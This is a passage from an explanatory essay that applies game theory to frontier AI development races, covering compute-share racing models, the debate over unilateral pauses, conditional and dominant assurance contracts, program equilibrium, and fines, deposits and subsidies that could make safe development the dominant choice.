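The formula also shows why each lab races harder when there are more labs. With a prize three times the size of each lab's business, two labs face a hurdle of 5.0 percent, three labs 8.3 percent and four labs 10.6 percent. The share of computing power used for research rises from 11 percent to 50 and then 95 percent, the most the model allows. Gan reaches the same broad conclusion as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although they split a fixed pool of resources among more firms and he gives each new lab its own computers.

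### What one lab's restraint achieves

Suppose one of Gan's labs binds itself to a lower research share and the others respond. Its restraint makes each rival more likely to win. If a rival's chance rises from one in three towards one in two, the contest is closer and a small lead changes the odds more, so the rival has a reason to speed up. But it also has a reason to slow down, because it expects more than before and a further gain matters proportionally less.

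The second effect wins if the prize is large compared with each lab's business. For a small amount of restraint, starting from equal labs, rivals slow when

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

and speed up when the ratio is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three labs the prize has to be worth more than 3 times the business, with four labs 8 times and with five labs 15 times. Anthropic's fear of a backfire is therefore more plausible in a crowded industry. Gan's main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small step by one lab has no effect on the others at all.

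Larger steps do slow the rivals, though not by much:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three labs adopted the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row one lab has practically stopped, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same share would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of the fall comes from the danger that the restrained lab no longer creates. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent research, the risk would still have dropped to about 61 percent, so their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. The two remaining labs still compete with each other for the prize, and their hurdle falls only from 8.3 to about 7.6 percent.

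Under Gan's payoff formula, the lab that stops (the last row) reduces its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1 percent and its expected payoff by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles. This is a milder version of the 0 and 8 in the running example. If the lab instead limits itself to 5 percent research, it takes 10 points off the risk of catastrophe and loses only a few percent of its expected payoff, because the lower risk makes up for most of the lost chance of winning.

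That result depends on all labs being equally dangerous. If the lab that stops is the most careful one and creates only a tenth of the total hazard, and the others carry on as before, the risk falls from 75 to about 71 percent. The labs most likely to bind themselves may be the ones whose restraint reduces the risk least.

The labs in Gan's model also can't change their research share once the period has begun, so a rival can't start fast and then slow down if the restrained lab keeps its commitment. If labs could adjust partway through, rivals might respond more strongly to the commitment, or less strongly if they doubted that the restraint would last.

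### Why more safety spending can mean more speed

A developer might commit to spending more on safety without limiting its speed. Gan tests a stronger measure that requires every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. The labs respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no computing power for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

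The labs speed up because safety research makes delay less valuable. If the research has already removed much of the danger, another month of delay removes less, and *V* falls below the hurdle. The labs then go faster until *V* equals the hurdle again or they run out of computing power. Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but the labs move to 61 percent research and the risk ends up at 66 percent, so about a quarter of the gain is lost. A developer that shares its safety methods with rivals should probably expect to lose some of the gain in this way, though the race in Gan's example still becomes safer overall.

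The White House Accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it changes none of the terms in the racing hurdle and doesn't slow the race. It can lower the risk if the audits get labs to do more safety work, but only within the limits just described. Making its four layers of control compulsory still wouldn't limit speed. Gan doesn't model the auditing itself, so we can't tell from his result whether auditors would catch a dangerous system before its release.

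In Gan's analysis, labs would also slow down as much as under a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each lab's research would make every project more dangerous. A single lab can't bring this about by committing to publish, because rivals could use its findings and keep their own secret. The analysis also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything the labs published.

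### Should a safety-minded lab stop on its own?

This question became a public argument in November 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander criticized a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" in his essay *Against SURA*. By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

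Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. His fallback, Plan C, relies on the more careful companies being ahead. According to Vitalik Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), these companies would widen their lead now and agree on a pause among themselves just before AI becomes extremely dangerous. They would then put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it just before less careful companies catch up. If they stopped today, they would have no lead left to use for that later pause.

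Nicholas Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, defends the same view in economic terms. Monitoring and delay are expensive, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, so an early pause looks more wasteful to him than to most of the people he is arguing with.

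Vitalik Buterin replies that Plan C amounts in practice to racing. Each developer that considers itself the responsible one concludes that it should win the race, and a nationalist who wants his own country to win reasons the same way. The plan also depends on the careful companies agreeing to pause at the end, and Alexander accepts that they might not. They may well find it hardest to agree at that stage, because a company that broke the agreement then would be closest to winning.

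Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. He proposes that a leading lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research, but keep its staff and move them to alignment and products. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams and invite other companies and countries to help strengthen the definition. If the others didn't follow, it would resume training.

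This answers much of the worry about losing the lead. Suppose the running example's payoffs arrive monthly, the race has 24 months left and both developers are playing Fast. If Row pauses for 3 months while Column carries on, Row loses 9 points. If Column then joins for the other 21 months, Row gains 63. When Row plans to end the pause after 3 months if Column refuses, the pause is worth trying if the chance that Column joins is above 14 percent. If Row would stay paused for all 24 months regardless, the chance has to be above 57 percent. Row would lose more from a failed trial if it couldn't make up the lost ground afterwards.

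Irving's pause isn't a binding commitment in Schelling's sense, because the lab can reverse it. The rival instead has a reason to slow down because the lab will start racing again if the rival doesn't. A rival that expected the pause to last regardless of its own actions would not have this reason. The lab has to intend both to pause and to resume if the rival keeps racing, but a company that has told its staff and the public that further training is too dangerous may find it awkward to restart.

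The two also disagree about what companies can be persuaded to do. Irving denies that a company willing to stop alone would more readily promise to stop if others do. A company that made such a promise would later have to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence" about its rivals, which he thinks companies rarely do. Pausing alone is simpler to carry out. His own plan still has part of this problem, because the lab would have to judge whether its rivals had followed, but it would do so after stopping.

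After Buterin's essay, Alexander restated his position in a reply that Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he sees no reason to press the better side to "unilaterally surrender", which he compares to asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with the analogy of a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than the competitor's.

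The analogies differ on whether the careful developer's own AI is a danger. A country can hold nuclear weapons without using them, but Pace's company is adding a second device that could kill everyone. The models differ on the same point. In the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, only the winner's AI matters, so a developer that stops alone removes no danger unless its rival is safer. In Gan's model, every lab's project adds to the hazard, so stopping helps even if nobody follows. Readers will find Alexander more convincing if they think the careful labs are much safer than the rest, and Pace more convincing if they think nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely.

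Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen and that people should prepare for that. He doubts the two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. He thinks reasonable calls to stop probably help even Plan C on balance, though he says the direction of the effect is unclear.

The AI Futures Project would apply something like Irving's sequence to a whole country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, the US would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

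Amodei rejects a pause in his second essay on pacing, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The company has taken two smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, and it is delaying a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that keeping to the waiting period throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying the training run while other research continues would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or slightly more. Anthropic gives up little of its lead by taking these steps, so its rivals have little reason to change their own plans.

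## Commitments that bind only if rivals also commit

As Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Dario Amodei supports a pause in frontier AI development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. If he turned that position into a promise, it would be a *conditional commitment*, which takes effect only if named others make the same one. The condition removes the risk that a developer binds itself alone and gets 0 while its rival gets 8.

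### The signing game

Suppose Row and Column have the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and both must decide simultaneously whether to sign an agreement to play Safe. Assume for now that nobody can break the agreement once it is in force (the next section deals with penalties for breach).

The result depends on when a signature becomes binding. The table gives the payoff of one developer under two versions of the agreement.

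| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1, a signature always binds:** sign | 6 | 0 |
| refuse | 8 | 3 |
| **Version 2, it binds only if both sign:** sign | 6 | 3 |
| refuse | 3 | 3 |

Version 1 has the same payoffs as the original game, with "sign" in place of Safe and "refuse" in place of Fast. Refusing is therefore strictly dominant, and the players face the same dilemma one step earlier, when they decide whether to sign.

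Under version 2, a developer that refuses can no longer get the 8, because its refusal also frees its rival to play Fast. Signing never does worse than refusing and sometimes does better, so it is weakly dominant. But mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, because if Column refuses, Row gets 3 whether it signs or not.

That equilibrium looks fragile, since any chance that Column will sign is enough to make signing worthwhile for Row. It becomes less fragile if we suppose that the legal work and the arguments with investors reduce the signer's payoff by 0.3. Row then signs only if it thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that Column will sign. This is again a stag hunt, but an easier one than the game in the first section, where Row had to be 75 percent sure that its rival would cooperate.

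A conditional agreement can also bring in the sceptic from the second section, who would build even if sure its rival would pause. Version 2 leaves only two outcomes, a joint pause worth 0 to the sceptic and a joint race worth −4.5, so the sceptic should sign. Only a developer that prefers a joint race to a joint pause has a reason to refuse.

### Paying the lone signer

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, found a way to get rid of the bad equilibrium. He imagines a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident loses 100 if he helps and nobody else does, gains 900 if everyone helps, and gains 950 if the others build the dike without him.

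Residents may therefore stay at home because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to free-ride. The mayor can remove the fear by announcing that work will start only when enough people have volunteered. If he waits until every resident has volunteered, nobody can free-ride either. This is an *assurance contract*, which works like version 2 of the signing game and has the same weakness. For a town of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one of them.

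His *dominant assurance contract* adds a payment to those who sign if too few developers do. In the running example, suppose a lone signer receives 0.5. Signing now yields 6 instead of 3 if the rival signs, and 3.5 instead of 3 if it refuses. Signing is strictly dominant, so each developer signs no matter what it believes about the other.

Since both sign, nobody has to make the payment. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which prevents the bank run that would have made the promise expensive. The payment can be very small as long as it exceeds the cost of signing, so 0.5 would still work if signing cost 0.3.

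Some evidence suggests that real people respond to such offers. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the payments had worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. In an earlier test by Cason and Zubrickas, described in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), the payments also increased the provision of public goods. The stakes for an AI developer would be far larger than in these experiments.

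Someone has to guarantee the payment. In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur does this and charges the signers if the contract succeeds. An organizer could charge each developer 1 point and still leave it with 5, which is more than the 3 it would get from racing. A government or a foundation could also guarantee the payment.

With only two developers, one could fund the scheme alone. Suppose Row promises to pay Column 0.5 if Column signs and Row doesn't. Column then does better by signing, whether or not Row signs. Row can work this out, so it signs too and pays nothing. Row can always avoid the payment by signing, so the offer is cheap for a developer that really wants an agreement.

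An outside funder takes more risk because it may misjudge what the developers want. If each of two developers has a 20 percent chance of preferring the race and refusing to sign, the funder will face a lone signer 32 percent of the time. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to find many people who value the result above some minimum. Tabarrok's calculations support this. The most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only about half the time when valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, but a contract with 100 people succeeds more than 99 percent of the time when valuations cluster around the average.

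### Free-riding outsiders and holdouts

With three developers, an agreement also has to specify how many must sign before it takes effect. Suppose each developer gets 6 if all three play Safe and 3 if all three play Fast. If two play Safe and one plays Fast, the Safe players get 4 each and the Fast player gets 8. The table shows one developer's payoff under two rules.

| The other two developers | All three must sign: sign / refuse | Two are enough: sign / refuse |
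|---|---|---|
| Both sign | 6 / 3 | 6 / 8 |
| One signs | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Neither signs | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

If all three must sign, signing is weakly dominant, as before, and a small payment to the signers of a failed agreement makes it strictly dominant. If two are enough, a developer that expects both of the others to sign does better by staying out and racing. The likely result is that two developers sign and the third free-rides. Tabarrok finds the same pattern in his model, where exactly the required number sign and the rest benefit at their expense. The 0.5 payment doesn't help here, because the outsider gets 8 by racing and would get only 6 by signing.

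Each developer would like to be the outsider, so all three may delay, hoping the other two will sign first. The two that sign must also gain from an agreement that leaves the third racing. If they got 2 each instead of 4, they would do better by racing, and only an agreement among all three would be worth signing.

Scott Alexander's Plan C includes a partial agreement of this kind, a pause among safety-minded companies. Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* that the pause would last only as long as the participants' joint lead over the nearest company outside the agreement, which is two months in one of his examples.

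Signers can make staying out less attractive if they can withhold some of the benefits. If losing access to chips, customers or safety research cut the outsider's payoff from 8 to 5, it would do better by joining. Tabarrok notes that when an organizer can exclude people who don't sign, signing is the dominant strategy however many signatures the contract needs.

Requiring everyone to sign solves the free-rider problem but gives each developer a veto. Suppose two developers have signed and the third demands 2 points from each of them in exchange for signing. They might agree, because they would each have 4 points left, more than the 3 they get without an agreement. The holdout would end up with 10. If two developers try this at once, the agreement may collapse. A developer that doesn't want a deal can also block it for everyone. If each developer is 90 percent likely to be willing, the chance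 that all are willing is 73 percent with three developers and 53 percent with six.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. It favours limiting the number of parties to keep the agreement flexible. A smaller group has fewer potential holdouts but leaves more countries outside, so the two leaders would also need assurance that nobody else was trying to build superintelligence.

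Holdouts can also affect when an agreement ends. Under some proposals, the restrictions would lapse only once countries had set up a joint AI project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if the project had to include a particular state, that state would have considerable influence over how long the restrictions lasted.

Employees could use an assurance contract too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal from 2026, asks researchers to promise to stop capabilities work for some number of months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab make the same promise. A website would publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the lab, and would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect. Secrecy limits the risk of signing a pledge that fails, provided the site can confirm where people work without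 alerting their employers. The proposal does not solve that problem.

The researchers' pledge requires enough signatures from every lab, so too few at any one lab would block it everywhere. The suggested list of seven labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where researchers may face consequences beyond losing their jobs. Foreign researchers in the United States could also lose their visas if their employer fired them for walking out. Once the pledge took effect, only conscience and reputation would hold people to it.

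### Programs that read each other

Commitments that depend on what a rival does are harder to handle than commitments that depend on whether it signs. If Row and Column each promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both playing Safe or by both playing Fast. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's.

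The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz avoided this circularity by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players hand in computer programs, which can read each other before they choose. Suppose that Row and Column both hand in this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, play Safe. Otherwise, play Fast.*

The programs match, so each developer gets 6. If Column submits a different program, Row's program plays Fast and Column gets at most 3. Column can't get the 8, because any change to its program also changes what Row's program does. Neither developer gains by switching programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. It supports Safe/Safe in a prisoner's dilemma that the developers play only once.

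Two programs that always play Fast are also an equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, because an extra space in one copy would make both sides race.

Later researchers designed programs that tolerate differences in wording. One such program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. This seems circular when two copies meet, but both find a proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough.

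Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead. His program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies that move. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a repeated-game strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

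Reading an unfamiliar program is hard in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Duclaux and colleagues list company bylaws and national constitutions among the devices that could serve as programs. A company could, for example, adopt a bylaw that stops large training runs whenever its rival has an equivalent one. But unlike a program, a bylaw depends on directors to carry it out, and they may be able to amend it. Lawyers could also disagree about whether two bylaws are equivalent.

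### Good agreements, lopsided agreements and threats

Kalai and colleagues worked out how much conditional commitments can achieve in general. One of their examples is a divorce in which each side can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and if both sides do it, they cooperate.

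The *commitment folk theorem* covers every two-player game with a finite number of choices. It states that a suitable set of voluntary conditional commitments can support in equilibrium any payoffs that the players can reach together, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure against the other's most damaging play.

In the running example, a developer can always secure 3 by playing Fast. The theorem therefore covers the 6 each from Safe/Safe, the 3 each from Fast/Fast, and many unequal deals. Suppose Row offers an agreement under which Column always plays Safe and Row plays Fast with a 40 percent chance, decided by lottery. Row expects 6.8 and Column 3.6. If Row has committed to play Fast unless Column accepts, Column does better by accepting, since it would otherwise get 3. Column could make the same offer with the roles reversed, and if both insist on their own offer,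 they get 3 each.

Cheap talk can help here, though it could not in the plain prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and colleagues compare choosing commitments to a buyer and seller choosing from a large stack of contracts in a real estate office, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to if they can talk first. Similarly, developers' statements about pacing might help them agree on the text of a shared commitment, even if the statements alone change nobody's behaviour.

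The same devices also allow extortion. Suppose Row has a third option, sabotage, which lowers Row's own payoff and leaves Column with 1 whatever Column does. Row can bind itself to sabotage Column unless Column always plays Safe while Row plays Fast three times out of four. Column expects 1.5 from giving in, which is better than 1. Row expects 7.5 and never has to carry out the threat. Column would have got 3 if neither side could make commitments. Column is free to make no commitment of its own, as the theorem requires, but this doesn't protect it from Row's.

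Private information complicates these agreements, since developers may know different things about how dangerous their systems are. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to commitments to reveal private information only under certain conditions. A lab could commit to sharing its evidence of danger with a rival only if the rival does the same.

### Voluntary commitments or sanctions for everyone

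If commitments are voluntary, a regulator might punish only developers that commit and then cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this with punishing every developer that cuts safety.

The model uses the same moves and per-round earnings as the online race experiment in the second section. Before a race, two developers can agree to play Safe in every round, and the agreement stands only if both accept. The model has five strategies.

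| Strategy | Accepts the agreement? | Play if it stands | Play if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Comply and punish | Yes | Safe, and punishes a cheat | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Stay out, be careful | No | – | Safe |
| Stay out, race | No | – | Unsafe |

Punishment slows down the developer that cheats. Under *peer punishment*, the other developer punishes the cheat and loses some speed too. Under *institutional punishment*, an outside body such as the European Union does the punishing, and there is no separate "comply and punish" strategy. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, an earlier paper by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, suggests that AI teams might punish a peer by refusing to share knowledge with it or by damaging its reputation so that it struggles to recruit. The paper also mentions cyberattacks.

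Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is earning more. The results depend on the risk that a developer loses everything if it always cuts safety. With their main settings, developers as a group earn more by racing if that risk is below 33 percent. Above 78 percent, careful strategies spread without help. Between those levels, developers would earn more if they were all careful, but racing spreads.

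Voluntary commitments work best in the lower part of this middle range, where "comply and punish" becomes the most common strategy. If a developer refuses to commit so that it can race, its opponent races too, which leaves no careful developer to exploit. The same happens in version 2 of the signing game, where refusing yields 3 instead of 8. Commitments reduce unsafe play here more than punishing everyone does, especially when punishment is weak or greatly lowers the punisher's own payoff. Cheats can still survive if punishment is too inefficient.

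When the risk is low, voluntary commitments have a different advantage over blanket sanctions, because developers can refuse the agreement and race openly. Punishment that is effective and easy to impose on everyone would suppress this racing even though it benefits the developers as a group.

This second advantage depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Under that assumption, "over-regulation" can include stopping developers from running a 30 percent risk of disaster. If the disaster also harmed the public, the case for exempting developers that openly refuse to be careful would be much weaker.

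The races also have only two developers, so no third company can overtake a pair that has agreed to be careful. Han and colleagues expect larger races to give similar results but leave group commitments for later work. The three-developer example above suggests that the number of signatures required would matter a lot in larger races.

### What counts as "if others pause"

The signing game has a clear trigger, because everyone can see whether a rival has signed. A pledge such as "We will pause if others pause" is much vaguer. The others might be two leading companies or every developer in the world. Pausing might mean stopping only the largest training runs, or also stopping small experiments and AI systems that do research on their own successors. A company that wants to continue can nearly always find a rival that hasn't quite met the condition.

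Even sincere companies will not stop if each is waiting to see the others stop first. A common starting date would solve this.

Mistakes can then end a pause that nobody wanted to end. Suppose two companies have paused, and each has a 5 percent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed. If either mistake restarts the race, the pause has only a 29 percent chance of lasting a year. If each company's monthly chance of error is 1 percent, the pause has a 79 percent chance of lasting that long. Irving argues for a pause that one lab starts on its own terms, partly because he doubts that companies would act on such uncertain evidence about their rivals.

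A discovery could also trigger a pause. Under a scheme that Lawfare discusses, a developer that finds a dangerous capability stops work on it, and other developers are told to pause work on similar models. They resume once the models meet predefined safety thresholds. This avoids the problem of who stops first, but developers would have to agree beforehand on which capabilities count and which models are similar. The developer that makes the discovery would also have to report it, knowing that the report would halt its own project.

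## Penalties and payments that make safety the dominant choice

In the signing game, nobody could break an agreement once it was in force. Real developers can, so an agreement to play Safe must also make a breach unprofitable. The simplest way is to impose a fine. Suppose any developer that plays Fast in the running example pays a fine *F*, and, for now, that inspectors find every breach.

| | Column: Safe | Column: Fast |
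|---|---|---|
| **Row: Safe** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 − *F* |
| **Row: Fast** | 8 − *F*, 0 | 3 − *F*, 3 − *F* |

A fine lowers the payoff from Fast in the same way as guilt over a broken promise, so it has the same two thresholds:

- Below 2, Fast is still strictly dominant. Both developers race and pay the fine, which leaves them worse off than before and nobody safer.
- Between 2 and 3, the game is a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other.
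- Above 3, Safe is strictly dominant, so both developers play Safe and nobody pays.

In the middle range, Row plays Safe if it thinks the probability that Column will do so is at least 3 − *F*. Row must therefore be at least 90 percent sure that Column will play Safe if the fine is 2.1, 50 percent sure if it is 2.5, and 10 percent sure if it is 2.9. A regulator that can't impose a fine of 3 still gains a lot by imposing one close to it.

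To make safety dominant, the penalty has to exceed a developer's gain from choosing Fast, whatever its rival does. Here that gain is 8 − 6 = 2 when the rival is careful and 3 − 0 = 3 when the rival races, so the penalty has to exceed 3.

The first gain can also be the larger one. Suppose being the only developer to cut safety pays 12 instead of 8, so the first gain is 6. With a fine of 4, a lone racer keeps 8, but two racers end up with −1 each. Each developer now wants to do the opposite of its rival. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A fine between the two gains keeps both developers from racing at once but still lets one of them race.

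### Detection and the ability to pay

If inspectors prove a breach only with probability *q*, the expected penalty is *q* times the fine. For Safe to be strictly dominant, the fine must then exceed 3/*q*. It has to be above 6 if inspectors prove half of all breaches, and above 30 if they prove one in ten. (Later sections take up who could impose such a fine and how to raise *q*.)

Larger fines can make up for weak detection only as long as the developer can pay them. Suppose it goes bankrupt after paying 10. The expected penalty is then at most 10*q*, however large the fine is, so Safe is strictly dominant only if *q* is above 0.3. If *q* is between 0.2 and 0.3, the largest fine it can pay produces a stag hunt. If *q* is below 0.2, both developers race.

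A regulator could avoid bankruptcies by taking a share of what a Fast developer earned instead of a fixed sum. Taking half would cut the payoff for choosing Fast from 8 to 4 against a Safe rival and from 3 to 1.5 against a Fast one. Safe/Safe would become an equilibrium, but Fast would still be the best reply to Fast, because 1.5 is more than 0. Even if the regulator took everything, a developer facing a Fast rival would get 0 from either choice, so confiscating the gains from racing can't make Safe strictly dominant.

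Very large prizes cause a similar problem. If every payoff in the table is ten times as large but a developer can still pay only 10, the gains from Fast are 20 and 30, so the fine is too small even if inspectors catch every breach. The fine can keep Safe dominant only until payoffs reach about 3.3 times their original size if detection is certain, or about 1.7 times if *q* is 0.5. A company that expects AI to earn it many times its present worth is therefore hard to deter with financial penalties.

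Some disasters would also leave nobody to collect the fine. If playing Fast carries a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe and *q* is 0.5, the minimum effective fine rises from just above 6 to just above 7.5, which is manageable. Charging developers only for the harm they cause works much worse, because nobody could collect anything for the worst harm. The penalty therefore has to apply to cutting safety, whether or not a disaster follows.

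A penalty is also easier to collect before the race is decided, because winning may put a company beyond the reach of the courts. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) repeat a warning that a company with extremely large AI profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### Damages and deposits

A fine usually goes to the government, but an agreement could send the money to the rival that kept its word. Suppose a developer that plays Fast against a Safe rival owes that rival damages of 4. If both play Fast, neither can claim damages.

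| | Column: Safe | Column: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Safe** | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| **Row: Fast** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |

Safe is strictly dominant, since it yields 6 instead of 4 against a Safe rival and 4 instead of 3 against a Fast one. Expected damages must exceed 3, the same threshold as for a fine. But a careful developer whose rival cheats now ends up with 4 instead of 0, so it has less to fear from a rival's recklessness or mistakes. It also has a reason to look for breaches, which might raise *q*.

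But damages can be too high. If they exceed 6, a careful developer earns more when its rival cheats than when its rival complies, and might be tempted to make false accusations. Bankruptcy limits damages just as it limits fines.

If developers pay a deposit, the penalty can be collected even from one that is later broke or too powerful to sue. Each developer gives 10 to an independent agent before the race and gets it back unless someone proves that it played Fast. A deposit of 10 still works only if *q* is above 0.3, but a developer with rich backers may be able to deposit more at the start than it could pay after losing a race.

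However, deposits tie up money. If borrowing costs 5 percent a year, a deposit of 10 held for two years costs a developer 1. That leaves it with 5 of the 6 it gets from Safe/Safe, which is still more than the 3 it gets from racing. If detection is weak, with *q* at only 0.1, the deposit has to be above 30 and costs at least 3, so developers would gain nothing from the agreement even if they could afford the deposit.

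### Promises that never fall due

A government could also pay developers to play Safe. A subsidy changes the choice between Safe and Fast just as a fine does, with the same thresholds of 2 and 3. But nobody pays a fine that works, whereas a subsidy of just over 3 for each of two developers costs the government more than 6 every time it works.

The payer can spend less by making the subsidy depend on what the rival does. Suppose it promises each developer 2 if both play Safe, and 3.5 to a developer that plays Safe alone. Against a Safe rival, Safe and Fast both yield 8. Against a Fast rival, Safe yields 3.5 and Fast yields 3. Safe is therefore weakly dominant, and if both developers play it, the payer spends 4 in total.

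Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, prove that this is the lowest possible price for someone who can promise payments but can't impose fines or forbid anything. For each player, take what it would gain by being the only one to depart from the desired outcome, and add up these gains. In the running example that is 2 + 2. (They accept weak dominance, so strict dominance would cost slightly more.)

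If the desired outcome is already an equilibrium, no developer gains by departing from it alone, so the payer ends up paying nothing. In the stag hunt from the first section, where cutting safety alone yields 5, the payer only has to promise 3.5 to a developer that plays Safe against a Fast rival. Against a Safe rival, Safe then yields 6 and Fast yields 5. Against a Fast rival, Safe yields 3.5 and Fast yields 3. Both developers therefore play Safe, and the payer never owes the 3.5.

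Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two computer users who choose between a fast server and a slow one and each get half the speed if they share one. An outsider who wants them to use different servers promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second. They therefore choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing.

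A fine and a promised payment can also work together. An expected penalty of 2.5 removes the gain from racing against a careful rival but leaves a gain of 0.5 from racing against a reckless one. Safe becomes strictly dominant if a developer is also promised a payment worth more than 0.5 for playing Safe when its rival races. This would help a regulator whose fines are limited by what developers can pay.

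These schemes require a payer that can see what each developer did and that the developers fully trust to pay. If the payer can prove only one breach in four, it has to promise more than 2 instead of 0.5. It also shouldn't promise too much. In the stag hunt, two developers that stage a breach earn 5 between them plus the promised sum, so if that sum is above 7, they earn more together by staging a breach than by both being careful.

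### Payments that developers offer each other

Developers might not need an outside payer if they could pay each other. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed*, proposed a scheme called the *compensation mechanism* for activities that harm someone else. In a simple case, one developer's speed endangers another. The scheme has two stages:

1. Both developers name a price for each unit of speed. The fast developer will pay the price that the endangered one names, and the endangered one will receive the price that the fast one names. The fast developer also pays a small penalty if the two prices differ.
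2. The fast developer chooses its speed, and the payments follow.

Neither developer sets its own price, so neither can profit simply by exaggerating. The fast developer names the same price as the other to avoid the penalty. If that price more than covers the harm, the endangered developer would like its rival to go faster, so it lowers the price it charges, and if it doesn't cover the harm, it raises the price. They settle only when the price equals the harm from one more unit of speed.

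In the running example, Row's choice of Fast lowers Column's payoff by 6 if Column plays Safe and by 5 if Column plays Fast. A charge of either size is well above the 3 needed to make Safe dominant. An earlier version, *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities and Public Goods*, emphasizes that the regulator doesn't have to know these numbers. The developers do have to know them, which is a strong requirement for companies that disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

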